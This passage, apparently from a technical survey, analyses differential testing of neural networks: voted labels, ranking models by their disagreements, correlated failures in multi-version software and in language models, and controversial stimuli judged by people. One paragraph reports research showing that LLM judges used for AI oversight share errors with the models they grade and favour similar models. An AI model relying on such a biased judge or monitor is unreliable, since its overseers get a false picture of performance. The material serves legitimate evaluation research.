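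Pei and colleagues tested voted labels by training on them. They added 100 images generated by DeepXplore, labeled by vote rather than by hand, to the training data of their three models that classify digits, then trained for five more epochs. They repeated this with 100 randomly selected images and with 100 adversarial ones. DeepXplore's images improved accuracy by 1% to 3% more on average than the others.

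A gain of that size is surprising, because 100 images are less than 0.2% of the training data. The three networks in the main experiments already classified more than 98% of the ordinary test digits correctly, so their accuracy on those digits could not have risen by 3 percentage points. The gain must have been measured on networks that started with lower accuracy, or on harder test images.

The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the voted labels from that of the images. Pei and colleagues could have trained a second set of networks on the same 100 images, labelled by hand or with the correct labels that MNIST provides for the seeds. If those networks had improved much more, it would have shown that the voted labels limited the first set's improvement.

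Training on voted labels also pushes the network that disagreed toward the majority's answer. If the majority was wrong, all three networks will then tend to make the same mistake, and comparing them will no longer reveal it.

Gao and Han avoided this risk by reusing the test set's labels for their altered traffic signs. Their results also allow a rough check of how well voting would have worked. Before retraining, the three networks' accuracies on the altered images added up to about 140%. If all three were tested on the same images and disagreed on every one, they gave about 140 right answers per 100 images, with at most two on any image, since three right answers would mean they agreed. The majority is right only when two networks are, so voting would have been right on between about 40 and 70 of every 100 images. This range fits the lower rows of the table much better than the top one.

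### Whose errors people found

Aghababaeyan and colleagues had people at a labelling company check images on which pairs of digit classifiers disagreed. For each of four pairs, they sampled 1,200 images generated by DiffGAN and 1,200 generated by DRFuzz. The labellers gave each image a digit or marked it as invalid. The researchers then took 1,000 valid images from each tool for each pair and counted how often each network was right.

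| Main difference within the pair | Tool | Only the more accurate network right | Only the less accurate network right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | DiffGAN | 74.2% | 12.1% | 13.7% |
| | DRFuzz | 48.0% | 28.2% | 23.8% |
| Training data | DiffGAN | 62.0% | 28.5% | 9.5% |
| | DRFuzz | 58.6% | 29.4% | 12.0% |
| Training algorithm | DiffGAN | 68.7% | 19.8% | 11.5% |
| | DRFuzz | 56.0% | 26.7% | 17.3% |
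| Settings | DiffGAN | 59.2% | 29.8% | 11.0% |
| | DRFuzz | 56.9% | 30.3% | 12.8% |

The more accurate network was right more often in all eight rows, though the networks in each pair differed in accuracy by less than two percentage points on ordinary digits. A tester who always trusted the more accurate network would still be wrong on 26% to 52% of these images.

Both networks were wrong on between 9.5% and 23.8% of the images, far more than their ordinary accuracy would suggest. If two networks with 99% accuracy made independent errors and gave the same wrong answer half the time, both would be wrong in only about 0.25% of their disagreements. Under the same assumptions, the shares in the table correspond to accuracies of about 44% to 70%. The assumptions are crude, but they suggest that when networks vote on images found by search, 60% is a more realistic estimate of each network's accuracy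 than 99%.

In most cases, ordinary test images also show more clearly which network is better. The two networks with different architectures made 74 and 50 errors on the 10,000 test digits and disagreed on 82 digits. Images that both got wrong add equally to both error counts, so the better network was right on 24 more of the disagreements than the other. If they never gave two different wrong answers to the same image, the better network was right on 53 of the 82 (65%) and the other on 29. If they sometimes did, the better network was right on more than 65% of the disagreements where one of them was right.

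For the four pairs, this gives shares of at least 65%, 74%, 85% and 71% on ordinary digits. Leaving out the images that both networks got wrong, the shares are 63%, 67%, 68% and 65% for DRFuzz's images, and 86%, 69%, 78% and 67% for DiffGAN's. Only DiffGAN's first share is higher than on ordinary digits. The number of disagreements found by search that each network classifies correctly is therefore a poor guide to how much more accurate one of them is in normal use.

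The labels are open to some doubt. The company marked between 3 and 34 of each 1,200 DiffGAN images as invalid (less than 3%). In the same researchers' validity study, which used images from longer runs, three judges had rejected between 9% and 20% of DiffGAN's digits. The company may have given a digit to many blends that the judges would have rejected. For those images, the network counted as right is the one that agreed with the labeller. The researchers checked 1,000 of the company's labels and found no mistakes, but a blend of two digits can have more than one defensible label.

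### A third model that chooses between two

If two networks fail on different kinds of image, another model might be able to predict which network will be right on a given image. Aghababaeyan and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to do this from image features computed by VGG-16. The forest does not use the networks' outputs, so only the network it selects has to run.

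For each pair of networks, one forest was trained on 700 labelled DiffGAN images and another on 700 labelled DRFuzz images. Both were tested on the same 200 images, half from each tool. The forests trained on DiffGAN's images chose the right network 79% to 87% of the time, compared with 70% to 78% for those trained on DRFuzz's images.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared the forests only with each other, not with the simple rule of always trusting the more accurate network. If the test sets had the same mix of outcomes as the table above, that rule would have been right on about 66% to 74% of the images, depending on the pair. The forests trained on DiffGAN's images would then have learned something useful, while those trained on DRFuzz's images would have learned little more than which network is better overall. With only 200 test images, a difference of a few percentage points may be due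 to chance.

The test also left out images on which both networks were wrong, because choosing either one would give a wrong answer. Counting those images as failures would lower the best result, 87% for the pair that differs in architecture, to about 71%. The method also still needs people to label disagreements, hundreds for each pair in this test, before it can use those labels to decide future cases of the same kind.

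### Ranking models from their disagreements

A developer choosing among many published models may only need to know which model is right most often, not which is right about each image. In *Measuring Discrimination to Boost Comparative Testing for Multiple Deep Learning Models*, Meng, Li and colleagues (2021) use disagreements to choose which images people should label to find that model. An image that every model gets wrong is useful for finding faults but not for ranking, because it lowers every model's score equally.

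Their method, called SDS, works as follows.

1. Run all the models on the unlabelled images and take a majority vote on each image.
2. Score each model by how often it matches the vote, and pick out the top 27% and the bottom 27% of the models.
3. For each image, subtract the number of bottom models that match the vote from the number of top models that do.
4. Keep the quarter of the images with the largest differences, and ask people to label a random sample of them.
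5. Rank the models by their accuracy on the labelled sample.

Meng and colleagues tested voting on 80 image classifiers from the code-sharing site GitHub. The images came from ordinary test sets, not from a search for inputs that would put a particular model in the minority. The next table compares the vote's accuracy with that of the individual models.

| Data | Models | Accuracy of individual models | Accuracy of the vote |
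|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 28 | 88.2–99.6% | 99.2% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 25 | 90.1–93.4% | 94.3% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 27 | 70.1–85.3% | 86.1% |

On clothing and small photographs, the vote was more accurate than the best single model, so the models' errors must have partly cancelled out. On digits, the best model was more accurate than the vote, so a ranking based on votes alone would count some of that model's correct answers as errors.

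Meng and colleagues scored each ranking by its rank correlation with the true order. With 35 labelled images, SDS scored 0.64 for digits, 0.58 for clothing and 0.79 for small photographs. Images chosen at random gave 0.56, 0.30 and 0.53 respectively. With 180 labels, SDS's correlations rose to between 0.79 and 0.90.

They also ranked the models by treating the votes as the correct labels, which requires no human labelling. Averaged over the three datasets, SDS did better than this ranking only with more than about 105 labels, so a tester with time to label only 50 images would have done better in this experiment by using the votes alone.

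Plain voting has an obvious weakness, which is that a poor model's vote counts as much as a good one's. Suppose a task has two classes and a model with 95% accuracy disagrees with two models that are each 70% accurate. If their errors are independent, the lone model is right with probability

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.3 \times 0.3}{0.95 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \;+\; 0.05 \times 0.7 \times 0.7} \approx 0.78$$

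The majority is therefore usually wrong in this case. To give better models more weight, a tester must already know which models are better, which is what the ranking is supposed to determine.

One way out of this circle is to estimate the labels and the models' reliability together, as Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022) do in *LaF*. Their method uses no human labels at all. It discards the images on which all the models agree, since these cannot separate them, and takes a majority vote on the rest. From the votes it makes a first estimate of two kinds of number. Each model $j$ has a specialty $\beta_j$, which starts as the share of images on which it matches the vote, and each image $i$ has a difficulty $\alpha_i$, which starts as the share of models that do not. The probability that a model is right about an image is then

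$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_i\beta_j}}$$

where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms. The method then alternates between two steps. It estimates how probable each label is given the current numbers, and adjusts the numbers to make the models' observed answers more probable. When the estimates settle, it ranks the models by $\beta$. The name "difficulty" is misleading, because in this formula a larger $\alpha$ makes a model with positive $\beta$ more likely to be right. The starting value therefore appears to point the wrong way, and the later steps would have to correct it.

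Hu and colleagues tested the method on 165 models for images, product reviews and program code. On Amazon reviews, the method's ranking had a correlation of 0.80 with the true order, while SDS reached only 0.48 with 180 labels. On Java programs, the method's correlation was 0.96. The method was much less successful at picking the best model, which it did for three of the seven datasets.

Ranking is hardest when the models are almost equally good. Twenty classifiers of wildlife photographs differed by only 1.5 percentage points on ordinary test images, and the correlation was 0.39. On pictures from new cameras, they differed by 11.5 points and the correlation rose to 0.91. Misranking models that are almost equally good does little harm to a developer who only wants a good model.

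Votes become unreliable when most models are wrong. Hu and colleagues also tested blurred digits, on which the models' accuracies ranged from 32% to 85%. The correlation for SDS dropped to −0.03, no better than a random order, even though its final ranking uses correct human labels. The votes were probably often wrong, so SDS chose images that did not separate good models from bad ones. Labelling randomly chosen images worked about as well here as Hu and colleagues' own method, and much better than SDS.

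Hu and colleagues' method handled the blur, but it still relies only on the models' answers. If most of the models make the same mistakes, a model that avoids them looks unreliable, and the method may rank it near the bottom.

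## How often separately trained models share an error

Pei and colleagues expect that the compared networks will rarely all make the same mistake, because developers build and train most networks independently. DeepXplore cannot test this assumption, since it saves an input only when the models disagree. Measuring shared errors requires inputs with known correct answers.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

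Software engineers had relied on a similar assumption in N-version programming, where separate teams write versions of the same program and the system runs them together and uses the majority's output. In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently.

Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After the programs passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran them on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which they trusted after several million earlier tests.

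The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, and eight failed together in two of those cases.

Some failures would coincide by chance. If program $i$ fails with probability $p_i$, independently of the others, the probability that at least two fail on the same input is

$$P = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{k \neq i} (1-p_k)$$

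If failures were independent, the observed failure rates would predict about 126 shared failures in a million inputs, a tenth of the actual number. The gap is 100.51 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

Two programs' failures could be strongly linked. For example, a program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from California failed on 936, including all 323 of those. If the two had failed independently, they would have failed together on an average of 0.3 inputs.

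About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second possibility. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes on the same parts.

Programs that fail on the same input can still make different errors. Each program produced 241 true-or-false results per input, and Knight and Leveson counted a failure if any result was wrong. Two failing programs could have given different outputs, which a comparison would reveal. Comparing all 27 programs would have exposed every failure, because no more than eight ever failed on the same input. A tester with only two or three programs is much more likely to miss a failure.

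### The reply from supporters

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading supporter of N-version programming at UCLA, and three of his former students rejected the experiment, and Knight and Leveson quote their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics said that N-version programming is a rigorous process and that Knight and Leveson had studied a casual one. They considered 200 acceptance tests too few and the programming task too small to allow much variety. In their own study of six programs, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

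Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not show how often programs fail together, since different faults can cause failures on the same input. The UCLA study had not tested for independence, and its 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left programmers less room to differ. The strongest support for Knight and Leveson's position is a NASA study of 20 programs, in which John Kelly, one of their critics, took part. It used a development method close to UCLA's and also rejected independence.

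Voting still reduced failures in the original experiment. A single program failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, and a group of three failed on 0.004%, about 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the group would have failed on only about 0.0001%. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

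In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how often programs written by twelve language models fail the same tests, using 224 problems and five programming languages. If two programs fail $F_i$ and $F_j$ of $T$ tests independently, they should share $F_iF_j/T$ failures on average. In 65.9% of pairs, the programs shared significantly more.

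A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model had written all five, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the programming language or the prompt made much less difference than changing the model.

### Error consistency

Two accurate classifiers agree on most images simply because both are usually right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use a measure called error consistency to remove this effect. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two models' accuracies. If their errors are independent, the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong should be

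$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

If the observed share is $c_{\text{obs}}$, error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A value of 0 means that the models' errors coincide as often as they would by chance, and 1 means that the models err on exactly the same images.

Suppose two classifiers each make 10 errors on 100 images, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.82. If they share 7 of these errors, both are wrong on 7 images and both are right on 87, so $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.94 and $\kappa$ is 0.12/0.18, or about 0.67. If they share only one error, $\kappa$ is 0.

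For two models with the same error rate $e$, the formula also gives the probability that one is wrong when the other is:

$$P(\text{second wrong} \mid \text{first wrong}) = e + \kappa(1-e)$$

In the example, this is $0.1 + 0.67 \times 0.9$, or 0.7. Whatever the error rate, the result is at least $\kappa$.

Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen standard ImageNet classifiers and a network modelled on the brain's visual system. They used photographs and three kinds of altered image: silhouettes, line drawings, and pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. On all three kinds of altered image, the networks' errors were more consistent with each other than people's were. The highest error consistency, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 on line drawings, although the two networks belong to different families and have 121 and 18 layers. If they were about equally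 accurate, each misclassified at least 79% of the images that the other got wrong.

In 2019, Horia Mania and colleagues reported extremely high similarity between models on ordinary ImageNet test images, as Geirhos and colleagues note. The networks behind these results are older, but they include the generation that Pei and colleagues tested. The results cast serious doubt on the idea that separate training is enough to make errors independent.

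The networks' errors overlapped much less with people's than with each other's, so a person can catch many mistakes that a second network would repeat. On the images with conflicting shapes and textures, error consistency was 0.331 between people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet50.

Error consistency counts two models as consistent when both are wrong, even if their answers differ. Differential testing would catch those errors because the outputs disagree. A high $\kappa$ therefore shows that models fail on the same images, but not how many of those failures differential testing would miss.

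### Adversarial inputs that fool several models

An adversarial input made for one network often fools other networks too, an effect known as transfer. This is probably because networks trained on similar data rely on many of the same features. Their gradients then point in similar directions, so a change that lowers one network's confidence in the correct class also lowers the others'.

The one-neuron networks A and B from earlier illustrate this. A has weights $(2,-1)$ and bias 0, and B has weights $(1,1)$ and bias −1. A third network, C, is very similar to A, with weights $(2,-0.5)$ and bias −0.5. At $(1,1)$, all three have a sum $z$ of 1 and output "car".

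The shortest path to A's decision boundary ends at $(0.6, 1.2)$. There, B's sum is still 0.8, but C's has fallen to 0.1. In the same direction, changing C's answer would take a move about 11% longer than changing A's, while changing B's would take a move five times as long as A's.

A search for disagreements has to change A's answer without changing the other network's. Suppose it keeps the other network's sum at exactly 1. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two networks' weight vectors, the distance to A's boundary becomes

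$$d = \frac{z_A}{\lVert w_A \rVert \sin\theta}$$

| Network held constant | Angle to A's weights | Point reached | Distance from $(1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | (0.60, 1.20) | 0.45 |
| B | 72° | (0.67, 1.33) | 0.47 |
| C | 13° | (1.50, 3.00) | 2.06 |

Holding B constant hardly lengthens the path, but holding C constant makes it more than four times as long. DeepXplore is less strict, since the other networks only have to keep their answers, but it still has to make larger changes when the networks are similar. Larger changes are also more likely to produce an invalid image.

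The search also misses the inputs that transfer best, because networks that all switch to the same wrong answer still agree. The saved disagreements therefore exclude the most widely shared errors and are not a representative sample of the networks' errors.

### Measurements on language models

Most recent measurements of shared errors come from language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Among the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they measured how often the two gave the same answer.

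| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

These rates are close to the one half assumed in the earlier voting calculation. The random baseline is too low because models choose some wrong options more often than others. If one of three wrong options attracts 70% of wrong answers and the others 15% each, two models that are both wrong would agree 53.5% of the time even if they chose independently. A mistake in the answer key would also raise the rate, because two models that were both right would appear to share an error. The excess over the baseline therefore does not prove that the models have the same internal flaw, although a tester who compares answers will miss a shared error whether or not they do.

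Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that treats different wrong answers as disagreement. Their measure, CAPA, has the same form as error consistency but calculates the observed agreement from the models' probabilities:

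$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o \mid x)\,p_2(o \mid x)$$

Here $D$ is the set of questions, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities the models give to each answer option $o$. The expected agreement assumes that each model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong options.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy but only slightly with question difficulty, so difficulty alone does not seem to explain the trend.

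Shared errors also affect what Goel and colleagues call AI oversight, the use of language models to evaluate or train other models. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it evaluates may accept the wrong answer. In one case, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51%, compared with 41% for the small Qwen model). Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher scores even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

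The models in both studies are now old, but newer work also finds shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports tests of models that judge which of two responses is better. The errors of leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. The average correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and one with openly available weights. The experiment does not identify the cause.

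*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some correlation is unavoidable if the error is the gap between forecast and outcome, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

The link between accuracy and similarity may not hold for every task. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, stronger models wrote programs whose failures were less like those of other models' programs. A program can fail in many more ways than a multiple-choice question has wrong answers.

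Comparing models can reveal errors even when a majority vote gets the answer wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that when they chose a wrong option, they chose the same one 87% of the time on average. The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4%. If any other model was wrong on one of these questions, the answers would differ, so comparing all 15 could miss errors on at most 1.6% of the questions. Pei and colleagues' assumption that the models will rarely all be wrong therefore holds up well here, even though the majority is often wrong. It is less safe for the three networks that DeepXplore usually compares.

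### Which differences between models help

Using models with different architectures or developers reduces shared errors less than one might expect. DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 have different designs but shared most of their errors. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a base architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points and sharing a company raised it by 6.6, both small next to the overall rate of 42%. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that using a checking model from another family did not reduce the errors it shared with the judge it was meant to complement, though that experiment involved only two judges.

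Evidence on how training methods affect shared errors is limited. Geirhos and colleagues mention surprising similarities between image networks trained with labels and those trained without. Goel and colleagues found that errors converged more strongly among models trained to follow instructions, so sharing this kind of training may make models more alike.

Differences in training data matter most when the data cause the error. In Pei and colleagues' experiment with mislabelled nines, the comparison worked because only one network had learned from the corrupted labels. Two networks trained on those labels would probably have made the same mistake. Changing a random part of one network's training data is much less useful, since both networks' training sets will usually still contain the same kinds of image. A tester comparing driving networks would do better to include one trained on recordings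 from other roads, seasons or cameras.

A weaker model also tends to make different errors from a stronger one, but when the two disagree, the weaker model is usually the one that is wrong. The next table illustrates this for a judge that is wrong on 5% of 1,000 two-way choices, using the correlations of 0.42 and 0.07 from *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. The error rates are assumptions.

| Second judge | Its error rate | Disagreements | First judge's errors revealed, out of 50 |
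|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, correlation 0.42 | 5% | 55 | 28 |
| Less accurate, correlation 0.07 | 20% | 218 | 34 |

The weaker second model reveals six more errors, but people have to check about four times as many disagreements. The most useful second model is therefore about as accurate as the one under test and makes different mistakes.

*Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) cautions that common measures of diversity may partly measure how capable the models are. The raw disagreement rate has this problem because two poor models will disagree often even if they fail for the same reasons. Before choosing models to compare, a tester can label a small sample of relevant inputs and count how often each pair of models gives the same wrong answer.

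## Controversial stimuli: letting people decide between models

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, use human judgments to compare neural networks. They synthesize images that two networks confidently classify in different ways, then show the images to people and ask what they see. They count people's answers as correct because they want to find out which network best predicts human recognition and is therefore the best model of human vision.

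### Why ordinary images cannot choose between models

Accurate classifiers agree on nearly all ordinary images. Eight of the nine digit classifiers in the study misclassify less than 1.5% of the MNIST test images, so any two of those eight must agree on more than 97% of the images. Seven of those eight also predict people's answers to such images about equally well.

Higher accuracy does not make a model more human-like either. Golan and colleagues imagine a network that tells pets from wild animals by the traces a camera leaves in the image, since owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. This network could be more accurate than one that relies on the animals' appearance, although no person would tell the animals apart this way.

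People's responses to a controversial stimulus can help decide between two models. If model A detects a 7 but no 3 in an image, and model B detects a 3 but no 7, no human response can agree with both. Any response counts against at least one model, and against both if people see neither digit.

People only have to judge the finished image, so the experimenter can use human judgments even though they are slow and expensive to collect. In one published example, the search took 373 steps to turn noise into a controversial image, and asking people to judge the image after every step would have been impractical.

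### The controversiality score

The search takes two models, A and B, and two target classes, $y_a$ and $y_b$. It tries to make A detect only $y_a$ and B detect only $y_b$. The score of an image $x$ is the smallest of four numbers:

$$c(x) = \min\{\,p_A(y_a),\;\; 1-p_A(y_b),\;\; p_B(y_b),\;\; 1-p_B(y_a)\,\}$$

Here $p_A(y_a)$ is A's probability that the image contains class $y_a$. Suppose A gives 0.9 to "7" and 0.2 to "3", while B gives 0.6 to "3" and 0.1 to "7". The four numbers are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9, so the score is the smallest, 0.6. The search can raise it only by making B more confident that the image contains a 3.

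Golan and colleagues gave every class its own output between 0 and 1, because people can see no digit in an image, or two. A model could then give low values to all ten digits or high values to several. The usual class probabilities must add up to 1, which forces a classifier with ten classes to give at least one digit a probability of 0.1 or more, even for pure static. The researchers also adjusted each model's confidence, because networks tend to be too certain.

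The score has four parts because each class has a separate output. If the probabilities had to add up to 1, the minimum of $p_A(y_a)$ and $p_B(y_b)$ would be enough, since a model that is confident of one class could not also be confident of another. With separate outputs, both models could give 0.9 to "3" and 0.9 to "7". The two-part score would then be 0.9 although the models agree completely, while the four-part score would be 0.1.

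### Following the gradient from noise

A plain minimum is awkward for a gradient search, because its gradient reflects only the smallest number and ignores the other three. Golan and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation:

$$\tilde{c}(x) = -\log \sum_{i=1}^{4} e^{-\alpha v_i}$$

The four values $v_i$ are $l_A(y_a)$, $-l_A(y_b)$, $l_B(y_b)$ and $-l_B(y_a)$, where $l$ is a logit, the number that a model squeezes into the range from 0 to 1 to get a probability. Changing the sign of a logit turns a probability $p$ into $1-p$, so these values match the four parts of the score. Using logits also avoids the tiny gradients that a search on probabilities would have near 0 and 1, where the squeezing function is almost flat.

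The constant $\alpha$ sets how closely the formula approximates a minimum. If the four values are 2, 1, −1 and 0.5, the smallest accounts for 71% of the weight in the gradient at $\alpha = 1$ and nearly all of it at $\alpha = 10$. The search uses $\alpha = 1$, then 10, then 100, so it first improves all four parts together and later concentrates on the weakest.

Each search began with an image of random brightness values. If the resulting image scored below 0.85, the researchers tried again from new noise, up to five times. They counted an image as controversial if it scored at least 0.75.

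For digits, they estimated the gradient by raising and lowering each pixel and measuring the effect on the score, because one of the models had no gradient they could compute directly. With 784 pixels per digit, each estimate takes 1,568 trials. This is slow, but it needs only the models' outputs. For photographs, they computed the gradient directly.

### A comparison with DeepXplore's disagreement term

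With two models and $\lambda_1$ set to 1, DeepXplore's disagreement term is $F_A(x)[c] - F_B(x)[c]$, where $c$ is the class both models predict for the seed. The next table compares this term with the controversiality score, using $y_a$ in place of $c$.

| Part | DeepXplore's disagreement term | Controversiality score |
|---|---|---|
| A's confidence in its own class | Pushes it up | Pushes it up |
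| B's confidence in A's class | Pushes it down | Pushes it down |
| B's confidence in a class of its own | No term | Pushes it up |
| A's confidence in B's class | No term | Pushes it down |
| Combination of the parts | Weighted sum | Minimum |
| Starting point | A seed input | Noise |
| End of the search | First difference between the answers | No further improvement |

The two extra parts matter when people have to judge. Suppose A gives "7" a probability of 0.90, and B gives it 0.05 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine digits. DeepXplore's term is 0.85, close to its maximum of 1, and the tool would save the image as a disagreement. But B gives no digit more than 0.11, so it makes hardly any prediction that people could confirm or reject. The controversiality score for "7" against "3" is only 0.11, and the search would continue.

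DeepXplore also picks one model at random to push away from the common answer, whereas Golan and colleagues treat the two models alike. They make an image for every ordered pair of digits, 90 for each pair of models, so there is one image that A should classify as a 7 and B as a 3, and another with the digits swapped. Their score has no coverage term and no rule that keeps the image realistic.

### Nine digit classifiers and thirty people

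The nine digit classifiers differ mainly in what they learned. Some are discriminative models, which learn only to map images to labels, while others are generative models, which learn what the images of each class look like. One generative model, analysis by synthesis (ABS), has a separate variational autoencoder for each digit and chooses the digit whose autoencoder assigns the image the highest probability. A simpler generative model, a kernel density estimator, compares an image pixel by pixel with the training images of each class. Two of the discriminative models also learned from adversarial examples.

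Nine models form 36 pairs. Golan and colleagues selected 20 controversial images for each pair, 720 in all, and added 100 ordinary test digits. Thirty people rated all 820 images. For each digit, they rated the probability that the image contained it, choosing one of five levels from 0% to 100%. Their ratings did not have to add up to 100%, and they received no feedback.

Each person produced up to 8,200 ratings. The researchers computed the linear correlation between these ratings and a model's outputs for the same images and digits, then averaged it over the 30 people to get the model's score. A score of 1 would mean the model's outputs rise and fall exactly in line with people's ratings.

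| Model | Test error | All images | Controversial | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small VGG | 0.47% | 0.516 | 0.434 | 0.919 |
| Small VGG, also trained on non-digits | 0.59% | 0.592 | 0.498 | 0.918 |
| Predictive coding network | 0.42% | 0.567 | 0.490 | 0.921 |
| Capsule network | 0.24% | 0.541 | 0.439 | 0.921 |
| Adversarially trained, limit on each pixel | 1.47% | 0.538 | 0.459 | 0.890 |
| Adversarially trained, limit on total distance | 1.07% | 0.623 | 0.565 | 0.887 |
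| Capsule network that compares reconstructions | 0.29% | 0.643 | 0.566 | 0.912 |
| Kernel density estimator | 3.21% | 0.632 | 0.621 | 0.675 |
| ABS | 1.00% | 0.699 | 0.671 | 0.779 |

ABS predicted people's ratings best overall. The capsule network had the lowest test error but was second worst at predicting ratings of the controversial images, while the kernel density estimator had the highest test error but was second best. Accuracy on ordinary digits was therefore a poor guide to how human-like a model was on the controversial images.

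The ranking changed completely on ordinary digits, where the two generative models came last. The overall score mostly reflects the controversial images, which made up 720 of the 820.

No model can predict everyone perfectly, because people differ from each other and are not always consistent. Golan and colleagues therefore estimated a noise ceiling, the best score a model could achieve. They estimated its lower bound by predicting each person's ratings from the average of everyone else's. They show the ceiling only in a plot, but every model, including ABS at 0.699, scored significantly below even the lower bound. A correlation of 0.699 accounts for roughly half of the variation in one person's ratings.

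The images help explain the ranking. When two ordinary discriminative networks were paired, the images usually looked meaningless to the researchers, even though one network confidently detected, say, a 3 and the other a 7. Training on letters, scrambled digits and pieces of photographs did not fix this. When a discriminative network was paired with one of the generative models or with the capsule network that compares reconstructions, the image was almost always a readable digit, the one the discriminative network had missed.

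ABS is also unusual in having one network per digit, which might have been the real reason for its success. To check, the researchers trained ten small VGG networks, one per digit, and found that the combination was no more human-like than a single VGG.

### Seven classifiers of small photographs

The second experiment used seven classifiers for CIFAR-10. ABS reportedly does not work on such photographs, so Golan and colleagues included the Joint Energy Model (JEM), which learns both to classify images and to estimate how probable they are. Two groups of 30 people took part. Each group rated 420 controversial images, made separately for that group, and 60 ordinary ones. The two groups gave virtually identical results.

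| Model | Test error | All images | Controversial | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | 9.71% | 0.434 | 0.351 | 0.827 |
| Adversarially trained, limit on each pixel | 12.97% | 0.387 | 0.340 | 0.696 |
| Adversarially trained, limit on total distance | 18.38% | 0.373 | 0.337 | 0.622 |
| VGG-16, first trained on ImageNet | 4.37% | 0.302 | 0.166 | 0.894 |
| Predictive coding network | 6.66% | 0.274 | 0.208 | 0.812 |
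| Wide-ResNet | 6.22% | 0.268 | 0.162 | 0.795 |
| Kernel density estimator | 61.21% | 0.114 | 0.080 | 0.133 |

JEM performed best overall but was again significantly below the noise ceiling. Its correlation of 0.434 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in a person's ratings.

An interview published by Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute concludes that generative computations play an important role in human vision. The comparison between JEM and Wide-ResNet supports this, because they share an architecture and JEM's score on controversial images is more than twice as high. But JEM also refines its reading of each image in 20 extra steps, and Wide-ResNet doesn't. The adversarially trained networks weaken the case further, because they are purely discriminative and JEM did not score significantly higher than they did on the controversial images, so learning to resist small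 changes may matter as much as learning what images look like.

The instructions may have affected the result too. In trial runs, some people gave zero ratings to every image that was not a real photograph. Golan and colleagues then told participants that each image contained hints of at least one of the ten categories, asked them to give at least 25% to anything that reminded them of one, and offered a bonus for detecting difficult objects. People probably reported more objects than they would have unprompted, so a model that detected nothing in a meaningless image would score worse for an answer that many people might otherwise have given.

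### Objections and replies

Golan and colleagues defend judging models on controversial images, many of which look like nothing in the training data, because the unfamiliarity makes the test more severe. A flexible network can learn to reproduce human labels for one kind of image by almost any method, and only new kinds of images reveal which method it learned. They still regard ordinary images as a necessary benchmark. Vision scientists have made a similar case before. *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* describes artificial stimuli inspired by models as critical for exposing the limits of simple models, and contrasts these stimuli with photographs, whose content is uncontrolled.

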